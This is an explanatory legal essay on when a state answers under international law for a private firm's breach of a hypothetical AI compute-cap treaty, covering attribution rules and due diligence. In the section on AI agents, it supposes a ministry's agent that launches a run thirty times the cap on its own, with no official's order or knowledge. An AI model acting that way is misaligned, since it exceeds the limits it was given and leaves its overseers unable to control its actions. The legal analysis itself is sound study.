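# State responsibility when private firms break treaty limits, and what an AI treaty could make states answerable for

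## Why treaties bind states and not firms, and how responsibility arises

State responsibility is the part of international law that determines when a state has broken an international obligation and what it owes as a result. Its central text is the Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts (the Articles), which the International Law Commission finished in 2001. The Commission is a body of lawyers that the United Nations General Assembly set up to codify and develop international law.

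Treaties are agreements between states and bind only the states that join them. Private companies build most frontier AI systems, but they cannot join such treaties and so cannot break them. If governments ever agree on a limit for AI development, most of those able to exceed it will not be parties to the agreement.

In a hypothetical case, the over-limit run, a treaty joined by State A and State B caps AI training runs at 10^24 operations. An operation is one arithmetic step a computer performs while training a model. Firm F, a private company in State A, completes a run of 3 × 10^25 operations, thirty times the cap. State B finds out and complains.

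Strictly speaking, Firm F has not broken the treaty. Roberto Ago, the Italian jurist who shaped much of the Articles, explained why in the International Law Commission's *Summary record of the 1308th meeting* (1975). He said that a private individual is not a subject of international law, meaning one that holds rights and duties under it. The exceptions are chiefly crimes such as genocide, where international law binds individuals directly, and a cap on computing power is nothing like those. If State A wrote the cap into a statute or a licence, Firm F has broken State A's law, and State A's courts can punish it. Otherwise, Firm F may have broken no law at all. Either way, State B's complaint has to be against State A, and State B has to explain what State A itself did wrong.

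### From injured foreigners to general rules

For a long time, lawyers had no general way to answer that question. Until the late nineteenth century, according to Jorritsma's *International responsibility and attribution of conduct* (2021), legal writers did not treat state responsibility as a subject of its own. The first rules to develop covered claims that a government brought against another state when its nationals were injured or lost property there. A League of Nations conference tried to codify these rules at The Hague in 1930 and failed, largely because states could not agree on what they owed to foreigners. European and North American governments generally wanted an international minimum standard, while Latin American governments mostly held that foreigners could expect only the same treatment as nationals.

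The Commission then repeated the mistake of focusing on injuries to foreigners. Francisco García Amador, a Cuban lawyer and its first rapporteur on state responsibility (the member who prepares the drafts), wrote six reports on such injuries between 1956 and 1961. According to Crawford, the last of the five rapporteurs, the Commission barely discussed the reports.

In 1962 a subcommittee chaired by Ago found a solution. It proposed that the Commission leave aside the content of states' obligations and work out only the general rules on what happens when a state breaks one, whatever its subject. Crawford names human rights, environmental protection, the law of the sea and disarmament among the fields these rules would have to serve. Disarmament is probably the most similar of these to a cap on training runs.

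Lawyers now express Ago's idea as a distinction between primary and secondary rules. Primary rules, such as the cap of 10^24 operations, set out what a state must or must not do. Secondary rules determine when a state has broken a primary rule, and with what consequences. They determine whether Firm F's run counts as State A's act, whether State A has an excuse, what it owes, and whether State B may retaliate. The same secondary rules would apply if the treaty limited fishing catches.

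The Articles contain only secondary rules. They do not determine what "training run" means in the treaty or whether the treaty is in force for State A. The law of treaties governs those questions, as well as whether State B may suspend or leave the treaty because State A has broken it, which may be the first remedy State B considers. Jorritsma argues that the separation is less strict than the Commission made it look, citing the provisions on excuses, among others. Courts have still been able to work with the separation.

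Even with this plan, the work was slow. Jorritsma counts 45 years, five rapporteurs and 33 reports before the Commission adopted the final text on 3 August 2001.

### What weight the Articles carry

The Articles are not a treaty, and no state has ratified them. In 2001 the General Assembly took note of them and commended them to governments, but left open whether they should be adopted more formally. The Assembly's legal committee debated that question again in the autumn of 2025. The United Nations' summary of the debate, *Responsibility of States for internationally wrongful acts*, records that, as before, several delegations wanted to negotiate a convention, while others feared that negotiators would dismantle a text that courts already rely on. The committee approved, without a vote, a resolution to return to the question in 2028.

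Whatever authority the Articles have comes from their use and from the claim that they mostly write down customary international law, the rules that bind states because states follow them and believe they are legally obliged to. The United Nations' *Materials on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2023) gathers 453 instances, up to January 2022, in which international courts, tribunals and other bodies referred to the Articles, their earlier drafts or the commentaries on them.

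The claim about custom is true of some articles and doubtful for others. The United Kingdom's *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2025), a statement to the same committee, describes the text as part codification and part proposal for new law, and notes that states still disagree about the proportions. The United States Mission to the United Nations' *Statement at the 80th General Assembly Sixth Committee* (2025) finds "well-accepted rules" in a number of the articles but says that certain others, which it does not name, go beyond existing custom. Articles 1 to 3, which matter most for the over-limit run, are unlikely to be among the doubtful ones, since they restate what international courts have held repeatedly since the 1920s.

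The parties to a treaty can also decide for themselves what follows from a breach and exclude the ordinary consequences, because under Article 55 the general rules of state responsibility give way to special ones. The International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001) describes its rules as "for the most part residual", meaning that they apply where a treaty has no special rule. If the negotiators of an AI treaty write a cap and nothing else, State B's complaint falls under the general rules, including those on when a private firm's conduct counts as a state's, and these may suit the treaty's purpose badly.

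### The elements of a wrongful act

Article 1 is a single sentence: every internationally wrongful act of a state entails its international responsibility. The definition is in Article 2. There is an internationally wrongful act when conduct, which may be an action or an omission,

- is attributable to the state under international law, and
- breaches an international obligation of that state.

Attribution is the legal step by which the conduct of a person or body counts as the conduct of a state. It is necessary because a state can act, or fail to act, only through people, such as an official who signs a permit or does not read an inspector's report. For this purpose, international law treats the state as one person, however its own constitution divides it up. Even if State A's AI regulator is a separate legal body that people can sue in its own name, its failures count as State A's in relations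 with State B.

State responsibility does not generally require damage or fault, though a reader who knows some domestic law may expect both. The International Law Commission gives the example of a treaty under which each party must enact a uniform law. A party that fails to enact it is in breach, and no other party has to show a loss. Similarly, State B need not show that Firm F's model has hurt anybody, unless the treaty makes harm part of the breach. Nor must it show that State A intended harm, unless the primary rule requires a particular state of mind. Some primary rules do require fault. The ban on genocide requires intent, and other rules require negligence or a lack of proper care. The cap's drafters therefore decide, knowingly or not, how much a complaining state will have to prove.

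A state can be responsible for omissions as much as for actions, and the Commission reckoned that states had based claims on omissions in at least as many cases. One of the best-known cases arose from the seizure of the United States embassy in Tehran. In 1980 the International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, found Iran responsible for the "inaction" of authorities who failed to take steps the situation plainly called for.

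Under Article 3, international law alone decides whether a state's act is wrongful, even if the state's own law permits the act. The rule goes back at least to the *Wimbledon* case of 1923. Germany had refused a ship passage through the Kiel Canal, arguing that its neutrality orders required the refusal. The Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice, held that those orders could not override Germany's duty under the Treaty of Versailles to let ships through. In 1932 the same court applied the principle to constitutions. State A therefore cannot excuse a breach by pleading that its statutes allow training runs of any size, or that its constitution bars the government from licensing computation. A government that foresees such a conflict has to resolve it before joining the treaty.

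An act can also be unlawful under domestic law without breaching a treaty, as a chamber of the International Court of Justice explained in 1989 in the *ELSI* case, about an Italian official's requisition order. If State A's courts convict Firm F of exceeding its licence, that does not prove that State A has breached the treaty. The conviction might even help State A, which could cite the prosecution as evidence that it took its obligations seriously.

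### Responsibility and liability

State responsibility arises from wrongful acts. International lawyers often reserve the word "liability" for a duty to pay for harm caused by lawful activity. Suppose Firm F had stayed below the cap and State A had supervised it properly, but the finished model had still caused damage in State B. Nobody would have broken the treaty, and State A would owe nothing under the Articles.

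State A would owe compensation only if a primary rule obliged it to pay, such as a treaty clause requiring each party to cover damage from training runs on its territory, regardless of fault. Similar rules exist elsewhere. For example, a state that lawfully takes property for a public purpose may still have to compensate the owner. If State A had accepted a duty to pay and then refused, the International Law Commission would treat the refusal as a wrongful act, and ordinary state responsibility would follow. In everyday English and in domestic law, "liability" can mean this kind of duty to pay, responsibility for a wrongful act, or a firm's own debts to its victims, so a treaty that used the word loosely would risk disputes over which was meant.

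### Two routes to State A

State B can build its case against State A in two ways. It can argue that the run was State A's own act, because Firm F is so closely tied to the government, or acted so directly on its instructions, that the run should be attributed to the state. Or it can accept that the run was a private act and argue that State A failed in its own duty to prevent or punish it.

Ago illustrated the difference with a break-in at a foreign embassy. If a policeman breaks in and steals documents, the act is the state's. If a private burglar does it, the act remains his own, though the state may have failed to guard the building or to pursue him. In Ago's account, the burglary reveals any such failure by the state.

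Ago told the Commission that any act of a citizen once counted as an act of the citizen's state. By 1930 that view had disappeared. All twenty-three governments that answered the question before the Hague conference agreed that a state is not responsible for private conduct as such, only for what its own organs do or fail to do in connection with it. In the *Janes* case of 1925, a dismissed employee had murdered an American in Mexico, and the Mexican authorities had failed to take proper steps to catch him. The United States argued that Mexico had become an accomplice. The president of the claims commission called that idea a fiction, and most of its members agreed that the murder and the failure to pursue the murderer were separate wrongs, different in origin, character and effects, so Mexico was responsible only for the failure.

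Writers disagree on what to call the second route. Jorritsma calls it indirect responsibility, but Ago disliked the term because a state that fails to act is answering directly for its own omission. Writers do agree on the substance, and it remains in use. In July 2025 the International Court of Justice gave an advisory opinion on what states must do about climate change, for which private emitters bear much of the blame. According to Clifford Chance's *The ICJ clarifies the legal duty of States to safeguard the climate* (2025), the court concluded that a state that regulates private actors inadequately may breach its own obligations.

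The two routes require State B to prove different things. On the first, it must tie Firm F to the government, which is hard with an ordinary commercial company. If it succeeds, State A has itself exceeded the cap, and State A's good intentions probably do not matter. On the second, State B does not have to dispute Firm F's independence, but it needs a different primary rule that obliges State A to supervise its firms. A treaty that contained only the cap might not include such a duty, and State B would then have to read the duty into the cap or find it elsewhere in international law.

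## When a firm's conduct counts as the state's own

To succeed on the first route, State B has to show that the run was State A's own act, which international law makes hard. The International Law Commission observed that, in theory, a state could answer for the conduct of every person and company linked to it by nationality, residence or incorporation. Under that rule, which international law does not follow, Firm F's run would automatically be State A's because Firm F is a company of State A.

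The Commission avoided such a rule to limit responsibility to conduct that engages the state "as an organization", and to recognise the autonomy of people who act on their own account. The general rule is therefore that a state answers for its organs of government, and for others who act under the direction, instigation or control of those organs. Varga (2020), in *Establishing state responsibility in the absence of effective government*, points out that a claimant in practice has to trace private conduct back to the government, so State B has to connect the run to a government official.

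The Articles contain a closed list of grounds for attributing conduct to a state. State B may rely on several at once. If none applies, the run counts as private conduct unless State A has specifically undertaken to answer for it, as states have done in a few treaties. Some grounds, such as the rule on rebels who become the government, have little to do with AI companies. The four that matter here concern state organs, bodies with public powers, private parties under a state's instructions or control, and conduct that a state later adopts.

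### State organs

Suppose a laboratory inside State A's science ministry carries out the run. Under Article 4, the conduct of any state organ is an act of the state, whatever the organ's function or rank, and whether it belongs to the central government or to a region. In 1999 the International Court of Justice held that the Governor of Arizona had to act in line with the international undertakings of the United States. A provincial government's laboratory would count too, even if State A's constitution gave the central government no power over it. A laboratory's conduct would still be attributed to State A if it were selling access to its models, because attribution does not depend on whether an organ's conduct is commercial.

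Article 4 adds that an organ "includes" any person or body with that status under the state's own law. The International Law Commission chose the word so that a state could not escape responsibility by denying official status to a body that acts as one of its organs. The International Court of Justice has gone a little further, accepting that a body with no official status may count as an organ if it depends completely on the state and is merely its instrument. The standard is very high. The Court found that neither the Nicaraguan rebels whom the United States supported in the 1980s nor the Bosnian Serb army of the 1990s met it. A commercial laboratory with its own investors, customers and management would fall far short.

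Under Article 7, a state is responsible for an organ that exceeds its authority or disobeys instructions, provided the organ acts in its official capacity. In the *Caire* case of 1929, two Mexican officers failed to extort money from a French national, took him to a barracks and shot him. The claims commission held Mexico responsible because the officers had acted under cover of their status and used means that their status gave them. Spain had explained in 1898 that without such a rule, a claimant would in most cases have no practical way of proving whether an agent had acted on orders. So if an engineer at the ministry's laboratory enlarges a training run against explicit orders, State A has still exceeded the cap, but if the engineer trains a model at home on rented computers, that is private conduct.

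### Companies with public powers

Under Article 5, the conduct of a body that is not a state organ, such as a private company, is attributed to the state if the state's law empowers the body to exercise "elements of the governmental authority" and it is acting in that capacity on the occasion in question. The International Law Commission gives the examples of a security firm that guards prisoners and an airline with delegated powers over immigration. If a railway company has its own police force, its policing is attributed to the state, but its ticket sales and purchases of rolling stock are not.

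Article 5 does not define "governmental authority". The Commission said that, beyond a certain limit, what counts as governmental depends on a society's history and traditions. It added that it matters how the state confers the powers, for what purpose, and how far the body must account to the government for using them. Varga records that the United Kingdom repeatedly asked for a clearer definition, while the Netherlands thought the vagueness unavoidable. This could lead to disputes over borderline cases, such as a company charged by law with building the models that a state's courts or tax authorities use. But an ordinary company that trains a model to sell is doing business, so Article 5 does not cover it.

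A licence does not by itself make a firm's conduct the state's own. For Article 5 to apply, the state's law must specifically authorise the conduct as an exercise of public authority. Permitting the activity as part of the general regulation of the community is not enough. Otherwise, a state would be responsible for the conduct of every licensed driver, bank and pharmacy in its territory.

Granting the licence, however, is State A's own conduct, because the regulator is an organ of the state. The International Law Commission, citing a 1988 trade dispute over Japanese semiconductors, says that informal government guidance to industry is likewise clearly attributable to the state, whether or not it breaches an obligation. If State A's regulator approved Firm F's run of 3 × 10^25 operations, the approval would be State A's act, but the run would still be Firm F's. Whether the approval would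 break the treaty would depend on the cap's wording. "No party shall conduct a training run above 10^24 operations" arguably does not cover permits, while "no party shall conduct or permit" one plainly does.

Article 5 is more likely to matter for the companies that check AI developers than for the developers. Suppose State A's law gives a private auditor the power to inspect data centres and halt runs that exceed the cap. If the auditor lets Firm F's run proceed, it is exercising a power of the state, and its failure counts as State A's. That holds even if the auditor decides independently of the government. It also holds if the auditor ignores its mandate, because Article 7 applies to such bodies too. A government that privatises the enforcement of a treaty therefore remains responsible for how well that enforcement works.

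### Instructions, direction and control

Under Article 8, a private person's conduct is an act of the state if a state organ instructed, directed or controlled it. Any one of the three is enough, but it must relate to the specific conduct that the claimant complains about.

If a minister of State A orders Firm F to train a model with 3 × 10^25 operations, the run is State A's act, even though Firm F is private and training models is not a government function. This is the clearest case for attributing a private run to a state, at least if State B can obtain the order.

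A firm's conduct is harder to attribute to the state when the state's instructions were vague. A minister who tells Firm F to catch up with its rivals in State B has not told it to exceed the cap, even if everyone in the room understood that it might. The International Law Commission says that a state that gives lawful instructions to people outside its organs does not generally assume the risk that they will carry them out unlawfully. If they do more than the state asked, the test is whether the additional conduct was incidental to the mission or clearly went beyond it.

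Suppose State A's defence ministry orders a model from Firm F, a private contractor, and specifies a training run just below the cap. Firm F's engineers find that the model is still improving and let the run continue until it reaches thirty times the cap. If the engineers had been soldiers, Article 7 would have attributed the excess to State A. But Article 7 covers only state organs and bodies with public powers, and a contractor is normally neither. State A can argue that it asked for something lawful and that a thirtyfold overrun was not merely incidental to the job.

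The answer changes if the ministry had effective control of the run, for example because its officers supervised the training and decided each week whether to continue. The Commission says that conduct under a state's effective control remains attributable to the state even if the private party ignored particular instructions. Supervising the contractor closely therefore increases the ministry's exposure under Article 8. On its own, this rule gives the ministry a reason to supervise less, but poor supervision may breach a separate duty.

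### How much control is enough

The leading test comes from the International Court of Justice's 1986 judgment in *Case Concerning Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua* (*Nicaragua*). The United States had financed, trained and equipped the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government, and Nicaragua wanted the Court to attribute all of the contras' conduct to the United States. The Court refused. Even general control over a force that depended heavily on the United States did not show that the United States had directed the contras' abuses, which they could well have committed without that control. To attribute the abuses to the United States, Nicaragua would have had to prove that the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which they took place.

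*Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026), a proposal for holding those who deploy such weapons accountable, summarises the Court as holding that a group's conduct was not the state's own merely because the state financed, organised and equipped the group, selected its targets and planned its operation as a whole. The Court still held the United States responsible for supporting the contras, because that support was its own conduct and international law prohibited it.

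In 1999 the Appeals Chamber of the United Nations tribunal for war crimes in the former Yugoslavia disagreed, in the case of Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb. Some of the charges against him depended on whether the war in Bosnia was international, and the Chamber thought this depended on whether the Bosnian Serb forces were acting for Yugoslavia. It saw no reason why international law should set a high threshold of control in every case. It would look for specific instructions if the state was using an individual or a loose group, but "overall control" was enough for an organised force. Overall control meant more than providing money and equipment. It included taking part in planning and supervising the force's military operations, but the state did not have to direct each one.

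The main argument for this test is that states should not be able to evade their obligations by acting through private groups. An organised group has a chain of command, so a state that shapes the group's general activity does not need to order each act. And if a state answers for its own soldiers when they disobey, it seems odd that it should escape responsibility when it works through a militia whose plans it helps to draw up. Specific orders are also hard to prove, since a government that uses a private group to hide its involvement will rarely leave any for the claimant to find.

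When the International Law Commission finished its work on state responsibility in 2001, it leaned towards *Nicaragua*. It wrote that private conduct is attributable to a state only if the state directed or controlled the specific operation and the conduct was an integral part of that operation. It played down the conflict between the courts, noting that the tribunal was dealing with the criminal responsibility of individuals. But it left some flexibility by saying that the degree of control should be assessed case by case.

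The International Court of Justice returned to the question in 2007, in the *Bosnian Genocide* case. Bosnia argued that Serbia was responsible for the massacre at Srebrenica, where Bosnian Serb forces had killed more than seven thousand men and boys in July 1995. The Court kept the effective control test. Under that test, a claimant must show that the state gave instructions for, or had effective control over, each operation in which the violations occurred. General influence over the group's activities is not enough. The Court accepted that overall control might be a suitable test for whether a war is international, but said that whether a state is responsible for a particular act is a different question and need not have the same test. Its more fundamental objection was that overall control would make states answer for conduct that was not really theirs. Bosnia could not prove effective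 control, so the Court did not attribute the killings to Serbia, but it found that Serbia had broken its own duty to prevent them.

The choice between the overall control and effective control tests makes no difference for most AI companies, because the government does not control them in either sense. It would matter for a national champion. Suppose State A pays for most of Firm F's computing, and its officials sit on the committee that sets the firm's research plans and review progress every month, but the firm's managers decide how large each training run will be. Firm F then exceeds the treaty limit on one run, and State B brings a claim against State A. If the overall control test applied to companies as well as armed groups, State B would have a reasonable case. Under the effective control test, it would lose unless it could show that the officials had directed that run.

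State B should expect the stricter test to apply. The Court's view carries more weight here because its job is to settle disputes between states, and the Commission's commentary supports it. Some disagreement remains, however. Varga finds that the Inter-American and European courts of human rights have attributed private conduct to states on lower thresholds, which suggests that the standard can vary with the kind of obligation.

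The objection about evasion is also stronger for AI than for the cases the Court's critics had in mind. Dealings between a government and a leading AI developer are likely to be confidential, for commercial and security reasons. State B may be able to detect a very large run from outside, by its electricity use or its chips, without learning who decided on it. A treaty that relied on Article 8 would require the complaining state to prove the other government's role in that decision, which is the fact it is least able to observe.

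### Ownership and money

A state is not generally responsible for a company's conduct just because it owns the company. The International Law Commission starts from the principle that companies are separate from their owners, which international law respects unless the company is a mere device for fraud or evasion. Even if a state created the company by a special law and holds all its shares, the company's conduct is still, on the face of it, its own.

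The cases come largely from the tribunal that Iran and the United States set up to settle claims after Iran's 1979 revolution. In one, a state-owned oil company had taken an American firm's property. The tribunal did not attribute the seizure to Iran, because there was no proof that Iran had used its ownership to direct the company to take the property. The tribunal did attribute conduct to the state in other cases, where the evidence showed that the state had used its ownership or control specifically to achieve a particular result. Ownership alone is therefore not enough, and the claimant has to show that the state used it to direct the company.

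Whether a state-owned laboratory's conduct counts as the state's own therefore depends partly on its legal form. If the laboratory is a department of a ministry, Article 4 applies and its runs are attributed to State A. If it is a company whose shares the treasury holds, State B must show that it was exercising public powers or that the government used its position as shareholder to bring about the run. This difference applies even if two laboratories have the same budget, staff and political oversight. A government can distance itself a fair amount from its national laboratory by incorporating it, although a company that is in substance a state organ still counts as one.

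Funding ties the state to the company even more loosely, as *Nicaragua* shows. If State A gives Firm F money, chips and cheap electricity, Firm F's run does not become State A's. Providing that help is still State A's own act, just as supporting the contras was the United States' own act. Varga treats this kind of help as complicity and places it between attribution and the duty to protect others from private harm. State B could complain about the help itself if the treaty forbade states to assist runs above the cap, which a bare cap does not do.

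### Adopting the conduct afterwards

The rules described so far require a link between the state and the conduct at the time of the conduct. Article 11 allows a state to create that link later. Conduct that was private becomes an act of the state "if and to the extent that" the state acknowledges and adopts it as its own.

The main authority is *Tehran Hostages*, the 1980 judgment on the seizure of the United States embassy. The International Court of Justice held that Iran was at first responsible only for its authorities' failure to act, because militants had carried out the seizure. Then Ayatollah Khomeini announced that the occupation would continue to put pressure on the United States, and other Iranian authorities endorsed the policy. The Court held that from then on, the occupation of the embassy and the detention of the hostages were acts of Iran.

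Adoption has to be clear and unequivocal. The Court spoke of "approval" and "endorsement", but the International Law Commission thought those words too weak for a general rule, because governments often approve of events without taking responsibility for them. The state has to identify the conduct and accept it as its own, through words or behaviour. A government may accept responsibility even for conduct that it tried to prevent and deeply regrets.

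Now suppose that Firm F finishes the run on its own initiative and State A's government then takes over the model. If the government confiscates the model's weights (the numbers that a training run produces) and prosecutes the managers, it has not adopted the firm's conduct. If a minister only congratulates the engineers, that approval is not enough for adoption either. If the government announces that the run was the first achievement of a national programme and uses the model in its ministries, State B has a strong argument that State A adopted the conduct. The case is harder if the government starts using the model without comment. State B would have to infer adoption from use, and State A would reply that it had acquired a product without adopting the way the firm made it.

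The occupation of the embassy was still going on when Iran adopted it, whereas Firm F's run is over. If adoption applied only to later conduct, State A's adoption would cover none of the run. The Court did not have to decide whether adoption also applies to earlier conduct, since Iran was already responsible for the earlier period on the other ground. The Commission saw good reason to give unqualified adoption retroactive effect, and cites an arbitration in which Greece had endorsed and continued a breach of contract that Crete began before it became Greek territory. On that view, State A would be responsible for the whole run. It would be no defence that Firm F itself owed nothing under the treaty, because the obligations that count are those of the adopting state.

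Article 11 can also help a claimant who suspects secret instructions but cannot prove them. In 1960 a group of Israelis captured Adolf Eichmann, a principal organiser of the Holocaust, in Buenos Aires. Israel's foreign minister described them as volunteers, but they may have been acting for the state. The International Law Commission used the episode to show that a state's later adoption of private people's conduct can settle whether it counts as the state's own when it is unclear whether they acted under the state's instructions.

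### When an AI system acts and nobody gave the order

All of these rules assume that somebody acted. In a last variant of the case, State A's science ministry puts an AI agent (a system that plans and carries out tasks by itself) in charge of its computing cluster and tells it to improve the ministry's models. The agent decides that a much larger model would work best and launches a run of 3 × 10^25 operations. No official orders the run, and none learns of it until it is over.

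*Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* argues that Article 4 readily attributes an autonomous system's actions to the state whenever a state organ fields it, because an organ's conduct is the state's conduct whether a person or a machine carried out the individual action. Autonomy makes it harder to blame a particular person, but that is a separate matter. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026), which proposes rules for notifying legislatures about such systems, similarly treats deployment as the act that triggers state responsibility. On that approach, State B would look for a record of who configured and activated the agent, and would not need evidence of an order for the run.

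Boutin, in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence*, thinks this is too quick. The Commission wrote that a state cannot act without "some action or omission" by people. Boutin treats such conduct as a precondition and argues that it must also have caused, or helped to cause, the breach. The conduct of an operator who formally supervises a system, but cannot follow its reasoning or intervene in time, may not meet this requirement.

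Boutin traces a system's actions back to human conduct, and whose conduct counts depends on how the system works. Where an operator controls the system, as with a tool that helps a soldier recognise objects, the operator's conduct is enough. The operator of an air defence system in automatic mode has almost no influence, so the relevant conduct is the decision to deploy it and set the limits within which it fires. Systems that recommend targets for a human to approve lie in between, and attribution may rest on the conduct of either the operator or those who adopted the system. Boutin concludes that none of these systems creates a gap in state responsibility. For the ministry's agent, the decisive conduct is that of the officials who gave it the cluster without limiting the size of its runs.

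Boutin is less sure about a possible future system so independent that its behaviour is only vaguely linked to any human choice. One could treat such a system as itself an agent of the state, acting under the state's instructions or control within Article 8. That would solve the attribution problem, but Boutin is wary of it because it implies that machines are independent agents and supports the case for giving them legal personality.

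*Treaty-Following AI* is more willing to take this approach. It mainly proposes that states build AI agents which carry out instructions except where doing so would breach a designated treaty, so it also has to address agents that breach the treaty anyway. It sees a real risk of a responsibility gap under current law. But it reads the Commission's sentence generously, as requiring only that an act of the state involve *some* human conduct, and somebody will nearly always have deployed, configured or prompted the agent. It also denies that attribution depends on causation. Its position here is stronger than Boutin's, since the Commission itself distinguished attribution from a mere link of factual causality. If the ministry is an organ and the agent is part of how the ministry runs its cluster, State B should not have to prove which official's decision caused the run.

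*Treaty-Following AI* then describes ways existing law could cover agents that states deploy. An agent might be completely dependent on the state, because it cannot operate without the state's computing power. It might be under the state's effective control, because the state prompts it and can switch it off. Or the state might adopt its conduct under Article 11, although it is unclear whether a state can adopt conduct in advance. The paper advises against giving agents international legal personality, because doing so would separate them from the states that use them and blur the responsibility that treaties are supposed to create.

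The argument from the off switch is the weakest of these. In *Nicaragua* the Court looked for control that the United States had actually exercised over the operations, and an unused power is hard to describe that way. The argument would also make every private training run an act of the state, since State A can presumably halt any run in its territory by court order or by cutting off the electricity. The general rule with which the Commission began would then disappear. *Treaty-Following AI* could answer that an agent's operator can intervene directly and at once, as a government usually cannot with a company. The distinction is fair, but it is simpler to treat the agent as the ministry's equipment and rely on Article 4.

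None of this helps State B if the agent belongs to Firm F, because State B would still have to connect the firm to State A's government, whether a manager or a machine started the run. The agent's autonomy may even make that harder, since a minister's instructions to the firm are harder to tie to a run the firm did not choose. *Treaty-Following AI* suggests that a treaty could declare the actions of any AI system deployed under a party's "jurisdiction or control" attributable to that party. The paper is about agents that states deploy, but that wording would also cover Firm F's agent. State A would then be answerable for the actions of a privately owned agent more readily than for those of its owners.

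## What due diligence demands of a state

If State B cannot tie Firm F to State A's government, it can still argue that State A did too little to stop the run. The wrongful act is then State A's own omission, and it is hard to say how much its regulator should have done. To decide, international lawyers usually apply due diligence, the standard for judging a state's efforts to prevent, stop or punish harmful conduct by others.

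In business, "due diligence" means the checks a company makes on an acquisition or a supplier. A state may require its companies to make these checks, but its own duty of due diligence is separate and is owed to other states.

Due diligence requires a state to use adequate means and do its utmost to obtain the result, as Penelope Ridings explained in *Due Diligence in International Law* (2025), a talk to European governments' legal advisers. Ridings, a New Zealand lawyer, leads the International Law Commission's current work on the subject. A state that makes this effort has met the standard even if the harm happens anyway. To win, State B must therefore identify something that State A could reasonably have done and did not do, as well as prove that the run took place.

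### From warships to greenhouse gases

The best-known early case involved warships that private British firms built for the Confederacy during the American Civil War. The Confederacy had few shipyards, so its agents ordered ships in Britain, which was neutral. The Laird yard at Birkenhead built one of them, the *Alabama*. In the summer of 1862, the American minister in London sent the British government evidence of the ship's purpose. The papers went to a law officer who had fallen mentally ill, and several days passed before other government lawyers advised detaining the ship. By then it had left the Mersey on what looked like a sea trial. It took on guns in the Azores and went on to capture or destroy about sixty American merchant ships.

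The American claim could succeed even if the shipyard was not part of the British state. In the Treaty of Washington of 1871, the two governments agreed to arbitrate and wrote down the rules the arbitrators should apply. One rule required a neutral government to use "due diligence" to stop anyone in its jurisdiction from fitting out or arming a ship if the government had reasonable ground to believe the ship was meant for war against a friendly power. Britain maintained that the rule had not been law in 1862 but accepted it for the case.

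The treaty did not define due diligence. Britain argued for the care that governments ordinarily take in their own affairs. The Geneva tribunal set a stricter standard in its award of September 1872, holding that neutrals had to exercise diligence "in exact proportion to the risks" that a failure would create for either side in the war. Britain had ordered the *Alabama*'s detention too late to hold the ship, and its colonial ports had later received it freely. The tribunal also ruled that Britain could not plead that its statutes gave it too little power to act. It awarded the United States 15.5 million dollars in gold for the damage done by the *Alabama* and other Confederate cruisers, chiefly the *Florida* and the *Shenandoah*.

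The award measured Britain's duty by the danger to the victim, and many governments thought this standard was too strict for neutrals. When states wrote a convention on neutrality at sea in 1907, they dropped the phrase "due diligence" and required a neutral to use "the means at its disposal". The two measures can conflict, since a weak state may host a very dangerous activity. Courts have never fully chosen between them, and the modern standard includes both.

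In the following decades, arbitrators applied similar reasoning in cases involving foreigners and diplomats, such as the *Janes* case about the unpunished murder in Mexico. Ridings describes due diligence in this period as a corollary of sovereignty. Max Huber, the Swiss arbitrator in the *Island of Palmas* case of 1928, reasoned that a state with the exclusive right to govern a territory must also protect other states' rights there. The *Trail Smelter* tribunal applied the idea to air pollution. In *Corfu Channel* in 1949, the International Court of Justice stated it generally, holding that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to other states' rights.

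In *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay* (2010), the International Court of Justice explained more fully what a regulator must do. Uruguay had allowed a Finnish company, Botnia, to build a pulp mill on the river that forms its border with Argentina, and Argentina complained of pollution. A 1975 treaty obliged both countries to protect the river. The Court held that each country had to adopt appropriate rules, show "a certain level of vigilance in their enforcement", and exercise administrative control over public and private operators, for example by monitoring them. It added that general international law requires an environmental impact assessment where a planned industrial activity may do significant harm across a border, particularly to a shared resource.

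Argentina lost its pollution claim because the Court found no conclusive evidence, in Uruguay's regulations, the mill's permits or the monitoring data, that Uruguay had failed to act with the necessary diligence. Argentina won on procedure because Uruguay had authorised the works before informing the two countries' joint river commission, but the Court treated its own finding of that breach as sufficient redress. The case is encouraging for a government that has kept good records, but it also shows that a government can be in breach without any proven harm if it skips a step the treaty requires.

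In its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, requested by the General Assembly, the International Court of Justice applied the due diligence standard to greenhouse gas emissions. It found that all states have a customary duty to prevent significant harm to the environment, including the climate system, and it used due diligence to decide whether a state has met that duty. Private companies produce a large share of the emissions, but the Court did not have to attribute those emissions to states, because it held that the wrongful act was a state's breach of its own obligations, not the emissions themselves. In paragraph 428 it wrote that a state may be responsible for "not taking the necessary regulatory and legislative measures" to limit emissions by private actors under its jurisdiction.

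This advisory opinion is not binding and concerns the environment, but its reasoning about private emitters closely fits Firm F's over-limit run.

Under the Paris Agreement, the 2015 climate treaty, each party sets its own target for cutting emissions. According to Ridings, the Court held that parties must exercise due diligence in setting these targets, which have to be capable of achieving the 1.5-degree temperature goal. An AI treaty might similarly let each party choose how to supervise its firms. On the Court's approach, other parties could still challenge supervision that was plainly too weak to keep runs below the cap.

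### The elements of the standard

The most detailed official account of what a careful state does is in the Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities (the Prevention Articles), which the International Law Commission completed in 2001, the same year as the Articles. The Prevention Articles cover activities that are lawful under international law but carry a risk of significant harm in other countries. *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* (2026), a briefing by UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, quotes the central rule that the state where the activity takes place must take "all appropriate measures" to prevent such harm, or at any event to minimise the risk.

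The remaining Prevention Articles set out steps for following that rule. The state must pass the necessary laws, set up suitable monitoring, and require its prior authorisation for the activity and a new authorisation for any major change. It must base its decision on authorisation on an assessment of the possible harm, notify the states likely to be affected, and consult them if they ask. Like the Articles, this text is not a treaty, and some provisions have a stronger basis in custom than others.

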